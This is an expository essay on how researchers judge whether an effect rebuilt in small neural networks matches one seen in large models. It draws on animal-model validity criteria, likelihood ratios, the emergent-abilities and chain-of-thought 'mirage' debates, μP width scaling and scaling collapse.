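# Criteria for judging that a small-model reproduction is the same phenomenon as in large models

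## Why large-model effects are rebuilt in small models, and what "the same phenomenon" can mean

A reproduction is a small or simplified setting that researchers build to show an effect they first saw in a large model. For example, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) described enlarging an image-recognition model at Google until, at around 8 billion parameters, training broke down after a few thousand steps. Most researchers could not repeat a run of that size dozens of times, changing one setting each time. Later that year, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reported what looked like the same failure in language models of two sizes, one about a thousand times larger than the other, when they were trained with a higher learning rate than usual. This raises the question of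 what researchers can conclude about the large failure from the small one.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that machine learning traditionally relied on repeated controlled experiments on models of the size researchers cared about. When researchers can't afford those experiments, they use smaller models instead and face a question they could previously avoid, which is whether their results also hold for the larger models. This is a problem of external validity.

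### Networks and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A parameter count, such as the 8 billion above, is roughly the number of weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the outputs are wrong) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that shift. A very low learning rate makes training slow, while a very high one makes the weights overshoot, which can raise the loss. Researchers call it slow divergence when the loss rises steadily and does not recover.

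The transformer is the network design behind most current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that let a token draw information from other tokens. A head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query *q* and a key *k*, and compares them:

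*z*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the attention logit, the raw score that determines how much token *i* draws on token *j*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, each proportional to *e* raised to its score. If two scores differ by 1, the higher one gets about 2.7 times the weight, and if they differ by 10, about 22,000 times. So when attention logits become very large, a token draws on only one other token. Dehghani and colleagues found that this was behind their failed run. A language model also produces output logits at its last step, one raw score for each possible next token, and softmax converts those into probabilities.

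Training usually begins with pretraining, a long stage on a large, broad dataset. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data. A researcher who wants a small reproduction can therefore train a small network from scratch or fine-tune an existing one.

### Symptom, signature and mechanism

The symptom is the single visible effect that first draws attention, such as the diverging loss in the Google run. A signature is a pattern across several measurements, covering when the effect starts, what strengthens it, and what comes before it. The mechanism is the set of parts and steps in the network or its training that produce the effect.

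An internal cause of training instability can persist even when the loss barely changes. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (November 2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data, reports excessive growth in the learned factors that multiply the model's attention logits, in longer runs and larger models. At first this growth led to abrupt jumps in the loss and in the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that training computes for the weights. Adding a step that normalizes queries and keys helped stabilize training. But in one layer, the learned factors that set the scale of the queries and keys kept growing while the loss stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm rose only later.

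Psychology has a famous example of the opposite case, one symptom with two candidate mechanisms. Van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, describes an experiment in which some dogs received electric shocks they could escape and others received shocks they could not. When all the dogs were later given a way out, those that had received inescapable shocks passively accepted more shocks. The usual reading is that they had learned that nothing they did would help. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out a rival account, in which passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and an animal that can end the shocks learns to suppress it. The two accounts differ on which dogs did the learning, and watching the passive dogs for longer would not settle the question.

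### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who says that a small model shows the same phenomenon as a large one may mean that the behavior can occur in a small model, that it has the same trigger, that it has the same mechanism, or that it will respond to the same interventions.

If the claim is only that the small model has the same symptom, the reproduction mainly shows that the effect does not need a large model. This rules out any explanation that requires billions of parameters, but it does not identify what caused the failure in the large model. For example, almost any network will diverge if the learning rate is high enough, so it is easy to make a small network's loss diverge.

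If the small and large models share a trigger, someone who knows it can predict when the large model is at risk and avoid those conditions, without knowing why they are dangerous. But the trigger can be surprisingly hard to identify. Large models had failed with settings that worked at smaller sizes, whereas the small models failed when Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate. These are literally different triggers, connected by the finding that, without a remedy, the learning rate at which models diverge falls as the models grow. A team can therefore cross the same threshold by enlarging the model or raising the learning rate.

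If a small model shares a large model's mechanism, researchers can take the small model apart, switch off components, and expect what they find to hold in the large model too, including under conditions nobody has yet tried there. How much they can expect depends on how finely they describe the mechanism. "The attention logits grow too large" could be true at both sizes while the reason for the growth differs. Wortsman and colleagues presented evidence that the logits grow because the queries and keys themselves get larger, not because they point more and more in the same direction. They offered only a hypothesis about why this ends in divergence, which is that the logits depend on the product of two sets of weights and so rise with the square of the weights' size.

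In *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, the philosopher Lorenzo Sartori (2023) makes a related demand of experiments on animals. He argues that researchers must state which property they are carrying over from a laboratory organism to another species, and by what rule they translate it, before asking whether the inference is correct. He compares this to a treasure map, which a reader must interpret by its legend before checking whether the treasure lies under the X. Researchers who study neural networks must do the same. They don't expect a large model to fail at the exact learning rate that broke a small one, so they have to say what should carry over, perhaps the order of events or how the learning rate at which training fails changes with model size.

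If the claim about treatment holds, a team can test a remedy on the small model and then use it in the next expensive run. In the training-failure case, normalizing the queries and keys prevented divergence in both small and large models. I rank this claim highest because of what a researcher commits to by making it.

A remedy found in the small model will generally work in the large one only if the two share the mechanism at the point where the remedy acts and nothing else in the large model interferes. A mistake here wastes a large training run. But a remedy can work at both sizes for different reasons, so meeting one criterion in the ranking does not prove that those below it are met.

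### Criteria from animal models of mental illness

Psychiatry has argued about the same problem since the 1960s, and AI safety research already uses the comparison. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likens simplified AI systems built for testing safety methods to mice with induced diseases. Such systems are called model organisms, meaning models that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it.

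Histories of the criteria for animal models usually start with a 1969 paper on depression by McKinney and Bunney. Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, credits them with four criteria: an animal model should resemble the human condition in its cause, biochemistry, symptoms and treatment. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, went back to the paper and found five different requirements: analogous symptoms, observable and measurable changes in behaviour, agreement between observers, the same response to treatments, and reproducibility. Only symptoms and treatment appear on both lists. Willner thought cause and biochemistry unsuitable as tests because, for depression, both were still matters of research and speculation. Researchers who study large networks often have the same problem, because they do not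 know the mechanism in the large model.

Willner replaced the list with three kinds of validity, which *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, still treats as the common standard.

Face validity is resemblance in what an observer can see, and it can be extensive. *The chronic mild stress (CMS) model of depression* (Willner, 2016) describes rats that live with small, unpredictable stresses for weeks and begin to drink less sugar water, sleep badly and move less. Willner had argued in 1997 that such a rat could in principle qualify for a diagnosis of major depression.

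Predictive validity, as Willner originally used the term, is mainly about drugs. An animal model has it if the model responds to the treatments that work in patients and not to those that don't. A model has construct validity if there is a sound theoretical case that the animal's state is related to the human one. For example, infant monkeys separated from their mothers show symptoms like those of separated human infants, presumably from the same cause, although Willner noted that nobody agreed on how infant depression relates to adult depression.

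Of the eighteen animal models that Willner reviewed in 1984, he could assess five only for predictive validity, and only six were candidates for all three kinds of validity. One model he rejected shows how a drug response can mislead. Most antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine in animals, which made this a convenient test for new drugs. But they apparently do this by slowing the breakdown of amphetamine in the liver, so that more of it reaches the brain, and many drugs that are not antidepressants do the same.

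For networks, face validity corresponds to matching behaviour, construct validity to shared mechanism, and predictive validity to intervention transfer. An intervention transfers if a change that removes, causes or alters the effect at one size does the same at the other. The correspondence is weakest for construct validity, which Willner defines to include theory and original causes as well. Belzung and Lemoine thought construct validity covered too much, and proposed five main criteria, four of which they split in two, making nine in total. The right-hand column below extends their list to networks by analogy.

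| Criterion | What should be alike in animal and human | Counterpart in two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Homological | Species; strain | Architecture; particular model family |
| Pathogenic | Early conditions that create vulnerability; later events that trigger illness | Starting weights and data; trigger, such as a high learning rate |
| Mechanistic | Process that produces the symptoms | Mechanism |
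| Face | Behaviour; biological markers | Symptom; other measurements in the signature |
| Predictive | Link from trigger to effect; link from treatment to effect | Same conditions bring the effect on; same remedies remove it |

The finer list is useful because a model can meet one criterion and fail another. Lactate or caffeine can set off panic attacks, so a researcher can reproduce the link from trigger to symptom while knowing little about the mechanism in between. Conversely, removing a rat's olfactory bulbs produces some of the brain changes that accompany depression, but loss of smell does not make people depressed. Belzung and Lemoine also allow triggers to differ physically if they mean the same thing to each organism, as a cat does to a rodent and a bear does to a human. A high learning rate in a small model and size in a large one might be equivalent triggers in this sense, but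 someone has to show that they are.

Mice and humans share ancestry, which gives a biologist some reason to expect a shared mechanism before the experiment begins. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) points out that ancestry alone is a shaky basis when two species have had different environmental histories. Two networks have no common ancestry and share at most an architecture, data or starting weights. In the training-failure case they shared less than that, since the large model learned to label images and the small ones learned to predict text, but both used the same attention formula. At any model size, that formula guarantees that very large differences between attention logits will concentrate a token's attention on very few tokens, but training could still drive the logits up for different reasons in the large and small models.

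## Evidence from behaviour: how much a matching symptom shows

When a small model shows the same symptom as a large one, that is some evidence of a shared mechanism. How much depends on how likely the symptom would be if the mechanisms were different. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same) / P(match | different)

P(match | same) is the probability that the small model would show the symptom if it shared the large model's mechanism. P(match | different) is the probability that it would show the symptom through some other mechanism. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, the match is almost no evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

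A small model with the right mechanism will probably have a diverging loss, say with probability 0.9 (the numbers here are invented for illustration). But plenty of other faults make a loss diverge, so the probability of divergence without that mechanism can't be low either, say 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that the small model has the right mechanism should now be at 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

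Now suppose the researcher checks four elements of a signature, each of which appears with probability 0.8 if the mechanism is the same and 0.2 if it is different. Each match multiplies the odds that the mechanism is the same by 4. If the elements are independent under each hypothesis, four matches multiply the odds by 4⁴ = 256 and raise the probability from 20% to above 98%. When the mechanism is the same, each element is less likely to appear than the diverging loss was (0.8 against 0.9), but it is much better evidence because it seldom appears when the mechanism is different.

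The figure of 256 assumes that the matches are independent, which is rare in practice. For example, a jump in the loss often comes with a jump in the gradient norm, so a small model that matches on one will tend to match on the other even if its mechanism is different. Suppose that after the first match, each remaining element has a 0.9 probability of matching if the mechanism is the same and 0.6 if it is different. The combined ratio is then 4 × 1.5³ = 13.5, and the researcher ends with a 77% probability that the mechanism is the same. If the other three elements follow automatically from the first, their matches add no evidence and the ratio stays at 4.

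A mismatch lowers the odds that the mechanism is the same. With the original numbers, an element is missing with probability 0.2 if the mechanism is the same and 0.8 if it is different, so its absence divides the odds by 4. Three matches and one mismatch therefore give 64 / 4 = 16. A mismatch counts for more when the shared mechanism would almost always produce the missing element. If it would fail to do so only 2% of the time, the absence divides the odds by 40, and three good matches plus this one clear mismatch give 1.6, about as much as the diverging loss gave alone. Before counting a mismatch as clear, a researcher has to rule out model size as the sole explanation, since size alone can change the learning rate at which models diverge, for example.

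P(match | different) is the hardest number to estimate, because "different" covers every other mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. One way to get a rough estimate is to produce the symptom through a known, different cause and see how close the match is. The measurement also has to be the same at both model sizes. A shared name does not guarantee this, since researchers use "in-context learning" for two different measures.

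### What a signature can contain

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies abilities that appear suddenly during training. The team used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. They took five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. They then looked for the point at which each model could first complete a given prompt, such as a repeated string of digits.

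They then tried to rebuild the effect in small transformers. Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so they invented tasks that have one. In one task, the model sees 16 random bits and must output 16 new bits, each depending on only three of the originals. The model has to learn which three to attend to for each output. The table lists their findings in both settings by type of signature element.

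| Element | Pythia language models | Small transformers on invented tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Onset: when the effect starts, and how suddenly | The probability of the right token jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, at a point that varies with the starting weights | The loss stays flat and then drops sharply, at times that vary with the starting weights |
| Dose-response: how the effect changes as a suspected cause grows | Not measured, for lack of a known correct pattern | Longer inputs turn smooth learning into abrupt learning |
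| Order of events: what changes before or alongside the effect | Some attention heads go from near-uniform attention to recognizable patterns in the same interval | Two heads narrow their attention as the loss drops |
| Dependence on size and data | Larger models gain the ability earlier and in more of the runs | More attention heads make learning more efficient |
| Conditions under which the effect vanishes | Copying the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovers most of the missing ability | Adding the correct pattern to the attention logits makes learning smooth and almost immediate |

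The two settings agree in four rows, but the first and third partly repeat each other, because if learning an attention pattern causes the jump, the heads must change when the jump happens. The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks, since late in training the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too far to show whether attention changed first. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a jump with some other cause would probably not go away when the researchers supplied the attention pattern by hand.

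### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

By then, researchers had argued for years about abilities that appear suddenly, mostly as an effect of model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In the graphs that made the idea famous, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. Advocates of emergence took the jump as a sign that the larger models had gained a new capacity.

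Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed a duller explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and *p* improves smoothly with size. If the test gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is roughly

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

For a ten-token answer, a model with *p* = 0.80 scores about 0.11, one with *p* = 0.90 scores about 0.35, and one with *p* = 0.98 scores about 0.82. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 percentage points, while the smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 47. Measured by wrong tokens instead, the same models average 2, 1 and 0.2 errors, in direct proportion to the error rate per token. Small test sets exaggerate the apparent jump. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand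 attempts, so a test with a few hundred questions will probably record a score of zero. Errors are not independent, as the three researchers concede, but the formula gives curves of the right shape.

To show that a metric could do this by itself, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in small vision networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) with a single hidden layer on small colour photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, which leapt up at a particular size for certain cutoffs. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters and gave credit only if the network classified every image in a sequence correctly. They did the same with convolutional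 networks, an older design for images, on sets of up to five handwritten digits. In each case the smooth curve came to resemble the published graphs for language models, and it looked even more abrupt when they plotted only a few sizes.

This is a reproduction whose cause is beyond doubt, because the researchers put it there. It shows that a choice of metric is enough to produce a jump. It does not show that metrics produced the jumps in large language models, just as somebody who starts a fire with a cigarette has not shown what started last week's fire. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the vision experiments raise P(match | different). A sudden rise in a graph turns out to be easy to get without any sudden change inside the network, so a sudden rise can't count for much as evidence of one. (A researcher who picks the metric after seeing the results makes it easier still.)

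To learn how large models behave, researchers have to test the large models themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to arithmetic problems from the GPT-3 family, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. They also rescored the outputs of LaMDA, a Google language model, on multiple-choice tasks where its performance had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options. These are good tests because they hold the model's behaviour fixed and change only the measurement.

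"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret, because a widely used metric will show many sudden jumps in score whatever their cause.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* states in its limitations section that it does not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, quoted in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are Mirage*, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious position.

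Other researchers have since found thresholds that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exam questions, the team replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. Once the models passed the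 threshold, their scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

The threshold shared by all three sizes is useful as part of a signature, because such a match is less likely to arise by accident than a rise in a graph. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports something similar for models trained to recall and continue sequences. Larger models learned after fewer examples, but models of all sizes changed at about the same pretraining loss.

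Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both views. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But a study that trained only one model at each size, as most do, could find either a sudden jump or a steady line by chance. The split persisted when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

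Training a large model hundreds of times is not feasible, so researchers approximated this with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. In one group of runs, accuracy ended near zero because the models never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. In another, it reached or exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level. When many runs are feasible, the distribution of their outcomes is therefore a better basis for matching a small model with a large one than a single run at each size.

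The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the metric explanation as the main challenge to emergence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, accepts that explanation for some cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. It describes determining which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism as an open problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes jumps that come from the metric, transitions that depend on a model's finite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. It also includes the metric, the data and the series of models in its definition of emergence, which seems right because two jumps measured in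 different ways on different data hardly match.

### Chain-of-thought reasoning and the "mirage" study

Schaeffer and his colleagues used small networks to show how an illusion might arise, and tested the idea on large ones. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion about chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. They trained small transformers from scratch on letter-string puzzles, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning in general is largely pattern matching that stays within the limits of the training data.

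The puzzles use a few simple operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. The model receives a string and a list of operations, writes down the intermediate string, and then gives the answer. Since a program can generate and check such puzzles, the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. They varied the task (new combinations of operations, or new letters), the length (of the string, or of the chain of steps) and the format (by inserting, deleting or changing tokens).

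The models solved the kinds of puzzle they had trained on and failed on almost all others. After training on four-letter strings, they solved every four-letter puzzle and none with two, three, five or six letters. One model had learned to replace the letters and then rotate the string. When asked to replace the letters twice, which should return the original string, it replaced them correctly once and then rotated the string. Sometimes a model wrote the right steps but gave the wrong answer. It could also reach the right answer through the wrong steps, because replacing and rotating give the same result in either order. A little fine-tuning on the missing combination quickly fixed the failures, but Zhao, Tan and colleagues regard this as a patch rather than a sign of general ability.

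The same pattern appeared when the experiments were repeated with models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Two much larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both scored 100% on familiar puzzles after fine-tuning on the same kind of puzzle. On new combinations of familiar operations, they scored 8.5% and 0.01% respectively. After training on two-step puzzles, neither could solve one-step puzzles, and the better one scored 0.26% on three-step puzzles. Altering 5% of the tokens cut their scores to 32% and 10%.

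The small and large models match closely across a huge range of sizes and on more than one measurement. But the large models had gone through the same narrow training as the small ones, with 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples. A model that could reason flexibly before this training might well follow a fixed template afterwards. P(match | different), the probability of a match if the phenomena differ, is therefore high, and the match is weak evidence about how large models reason without retraining on letter puzzles. The experiment used retrained models because developers keep the training data of commercial models secret, which makes it hard to tell which questions fall outside it. The experiment does establish that narrow training produces narrow skills at every size tested.

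In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objected that the model was too small, at about 600,000 parameters by his estimate, and doubted that the results would carry over to models with a billion or more. The runs with larger models remove much of this concern, because the extra size made models learn the training puzzles faster but didn't help them outside the training data.

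Goedecke's objection to the task is stronger. He argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. Reasoning models do this in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". A model trained only on letter strings has no language to do this in, and the puzzles involve no choice of approach. The small setting therefore lacks part of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Goedecke also complains that the study has no human comparison, since people reason badly outside their own fields too. That is a fair point about the word "mirage", but it has little bearing on whether small and large models fail for the same reason.

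The training methods also differ. The small models learned by predicting the next token of worked solutions. Developers of reasoning models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Yuan and colleagues, in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* (2026), found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine existing skills in new ways, but next-token training on the same data did not.

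Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, in effect ran a direct test, using string puzzles much like those in the mirage study but with 24 operations. After training on worked three-step solutions alone, their model solved 4.8% of unseen four-step puzzles, the same failure that Zhao, Tan and colleagues had reported. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-step puzzles raised it to 42.6%. The model still failed more than half the time, but the change of training method multiplied its success rate by about nine. A model trained by the weaker method is therefore a doubtful stand-in for one trained by the stronger.

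Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended the ability to chain problems together only if the earlier worked examples had already included some chains, and notes the tension with Yuan's result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning mostly failed when a problem needed both. By contrast, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers trained on problems of at most four steps solved problems of up to eleven. The mix of training data seems to matter a lot, and nobody has yet reconciled all these results.

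The broad conclusion of the mirage study has therefore not held up. Models trained by reinforcement learning can solve combinations that were absent from their training, so chain-of-thought reasoning is not inherently confined to the patterns a model has seen. Several of the study's narrower findings have held up better. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models planning routes on simple maps did worse when the start and the goal were further apart than in training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy through reinforcement learning and still fall back on a brittle one when the problems get harder. The gap between written steps and answers also appears in large models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell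 says that training models to write out their reasoning makes them more accurate, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

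## Evidence from theory and from series of sizes

A match in behaviour is better evidence when a theory specifies beforehand what should stay the same as a system grows and what should change. Naval engineers have had such a theory since the 1870s, when William Froude towed model hulls through a tank to predict the drag on full-sized ships. Much of that drag comes from the waves a ship makes, and the wave pattern depends on the Froude number:

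Fr = *v* / √(*gL*)

A ship's Froude number is *v*/√(*gL*), where *v* is its speed, *L* its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The units cancel, so the number is dimensionless. A 100-metre ship moving at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of 0.32. A 4-metre model has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second, and at that speed it makes the same wave pattern, 25 times smaller. Towing the model at the ship's speed would produce a different wave pattern.

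Friction with the water depends on another dimensionless number, the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times length. In this example the model's Reynolds number is 125 times too low, and no towing speed makes both numbers match the ship's. Engineers therefore calculate the friction separately and use the tank only to measure the rest of the drag. Two systems are dynamically similar when all the dimensionless numbers that govern them are equal. The model matches the ship in its waves but not in its friction, so the two are only partly similar.

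Nobody has a complete list of such numbers for neural networks. The theory is most developed for width, which is the number of units (components that each compute a single number) in a layer.

### Keeping networks alike as width grows

Consider a network with one hidden layer of *N* units:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*s*) × Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φ(*w*ᵢ · *x*)

Unit *i* multiplies the input *x* by its weights *w*ᵢ, applies a fixed function φ, and contributes to the output in proportion to *a*ᵢ. All weights start as random numbers of about size 1. The researcher chooses the divisor *s* and the learning rate, and how they change with the width *N* determines whether a wide network learns like a narrow one.

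One choice is to set *s* = √*N* and keep the learning rate fixed. The random contributions partly cancel, so the output starts at about size 1 at any width. Each unit's effect on the output is scaled by 1/√*N*, so training shifts its weights by only about 1/√*N*. Each shift changes the output by about 1/*N*, and the *N* units together still change it by about 1. The network therefore learns the task while its units barely move. At a width of a million, they move a hundredth as far as at a width of 100. Researchers call such a network lazy because it keeps its random starting features and only recombines them. Practical networks do change their features, so the lazy limit describes them poorly.

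The maximal update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu named in 2021, fixes this. In this example it sets *s* = *N* and multiplies the learning rate by *N*. Each unit's effect on the output falls to 1/*N*, but the higher learning rate compensates, so every unit moves by an amount that does not depend on width.

| Quantity | *s* = √*N*, fixed learning rate | μP: *s* = *N*, learning rate times *N* |
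|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | About 1 | About 1/√*N* |
| Change in each unit | About 1/√*N* | About 1 |
| Change in the output | About 1 | About 1 |

In deeper networks the factors differ between layers, and they also depend on the training algorithm, but the aim is the same.

μP still leaves one number free. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divided the output by a further constant, γ, which controls how much the features change during training. Since width does not affect this under μP, γ is a good candidate for the role of the Froude number. They varied it from 0.00001 to 100,000. Networks with a very small γ were lazy, and if the learning rate was slightly too high, their loss shot up and then recovered. With a large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several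 steps. Early in training, networks with different large values of γ followed much the same path once the team rescaled time by the learning rate divided by γ.

A researcher can therefore make a small network learn abruptly just by raising γ. An abrupt drop obtained this way is weak evidence about the large model unless there is reason to think the large model has a comparable γ.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide a μP network must be before extra width stops making a difference. They trained image networks and transformers of many widths, mostly on data seen only once. On CIFAR-5M, about five million small computer-generated images, networks with a width of 128 behaved almost like the widest ones for the whole run. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks needed a width of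 about 512 to do so for four passes through the data. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000 for a single pass. These widths are all practical, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

The loss curves matched, and at large widths the networks also gave nearly the same output logit to the right answer on a single test image or word. Their internal representations converged, including the attention patterns of the transformers. Their sharpness also converged. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, and it helps determine how high a learning rate the network can tolerate. Agreement on individual examples is much harder to get by accident than agreement on average loss, because two networks can easily reach the same average loss while making mistakes on different examples.

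On ImageNet and on text, however, the narrower networks eventually fell behind the wider ones, and the narrower they were, the sooner this happened. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. The first is random variation in the starting weights. Its effect is larger in narrow networks, but researchers can remove it by averaging the outputs of many runs. The second is a lasting disadvantage of narrowness itself, since averages of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Repeating a small run therefore helps measure chance variation but cannot replace width.

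A width can therefore be adequate for studying an early effect but inadequate for a late one. If a network of width 500 tracks one of width 4,000 for only the first tenth of training, it is suitable for studying an instability that begins in that tenth, but poorly suited to studying an ability that the wide network gains near the end. Repeating data weakens the agreement between widths. When the team trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the training losses did not converge even at the largest widths they tried.

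### Scaling collapse

Vyas and colleagues compared networks after equal amounts of training, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, let training time grow with size. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, each for roughly the length that makes best use of the available computation. They then rescaled each loss curve:

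ℓ(*x*, *p*) = [*L*(*x* *t*\*(*p*), *p*) − *L*₀] / [*L*(*t*\*(*p*), *p*) − *L*₀]

*L* is the loss of a model with *p* parameters, *t*\*(*p*) is the full length of its training, and *x* is the fraction of training completed. *L*₀ is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long its training. The formula divides the loss above *L*₀ by its value at the end of training. After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes nearly coincided, which the team calls scaling collapse.

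Part of the explanation is simple. With a constant learning rate, the loss is roughly *L*₀ plus one term that shrinks with training time and another that shrinks with model size:

*L* = *L*₀ + *t*⁻ᵘ + *p*⁻ᵛ

For the best use of computation, the two terms at the end of training must stay in a fixed ratio *r* = *v*/*u*. Substituting this into the formula for ℓ makes the model size cancel:

ℓ = (*r* *x*⁻ᵘ + 1) / (*r* + 1)

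If *r* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, for example, every model in the series has 1.5 times its final removable loss a quarter of the way through training. The ratio *r* serves much the same purpose here as the Froude number does for ships. If the larger models train for too long or too short a time, *r* changes and the curves separate.

Qiu and colleagues compared the spread between the rescaled curves with the spread between runs of the same model using different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. With a constant learning rate, the two spreads were about equal. When the learning rate fell towards zero, the rescaled curves agreed more closely than repeated runs of a single model for up to the last half of training. They call this supercollapse. It is possible because the formula divides each run's loss by its own final loss, so if chance raises the loss throughout a run,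 much of that increase cancels out.

This also makes some of the agreement automatic. Every curve ends at exactly 1, however badly matched the models are, so the curves will be close just before the end too. The team also fitted *L*₀ to the data, and values far from the fitted one spoiled the collapse. Only the shape of the curves before the end is evidence of similarity.

The shape can nevertheless show differences that are not visible in the final loss. In another experiment, on simpler networks, Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with one learning rate for all widths. The collapse broke down, even among small networks whose final losses were virtually identical under the two schemes.

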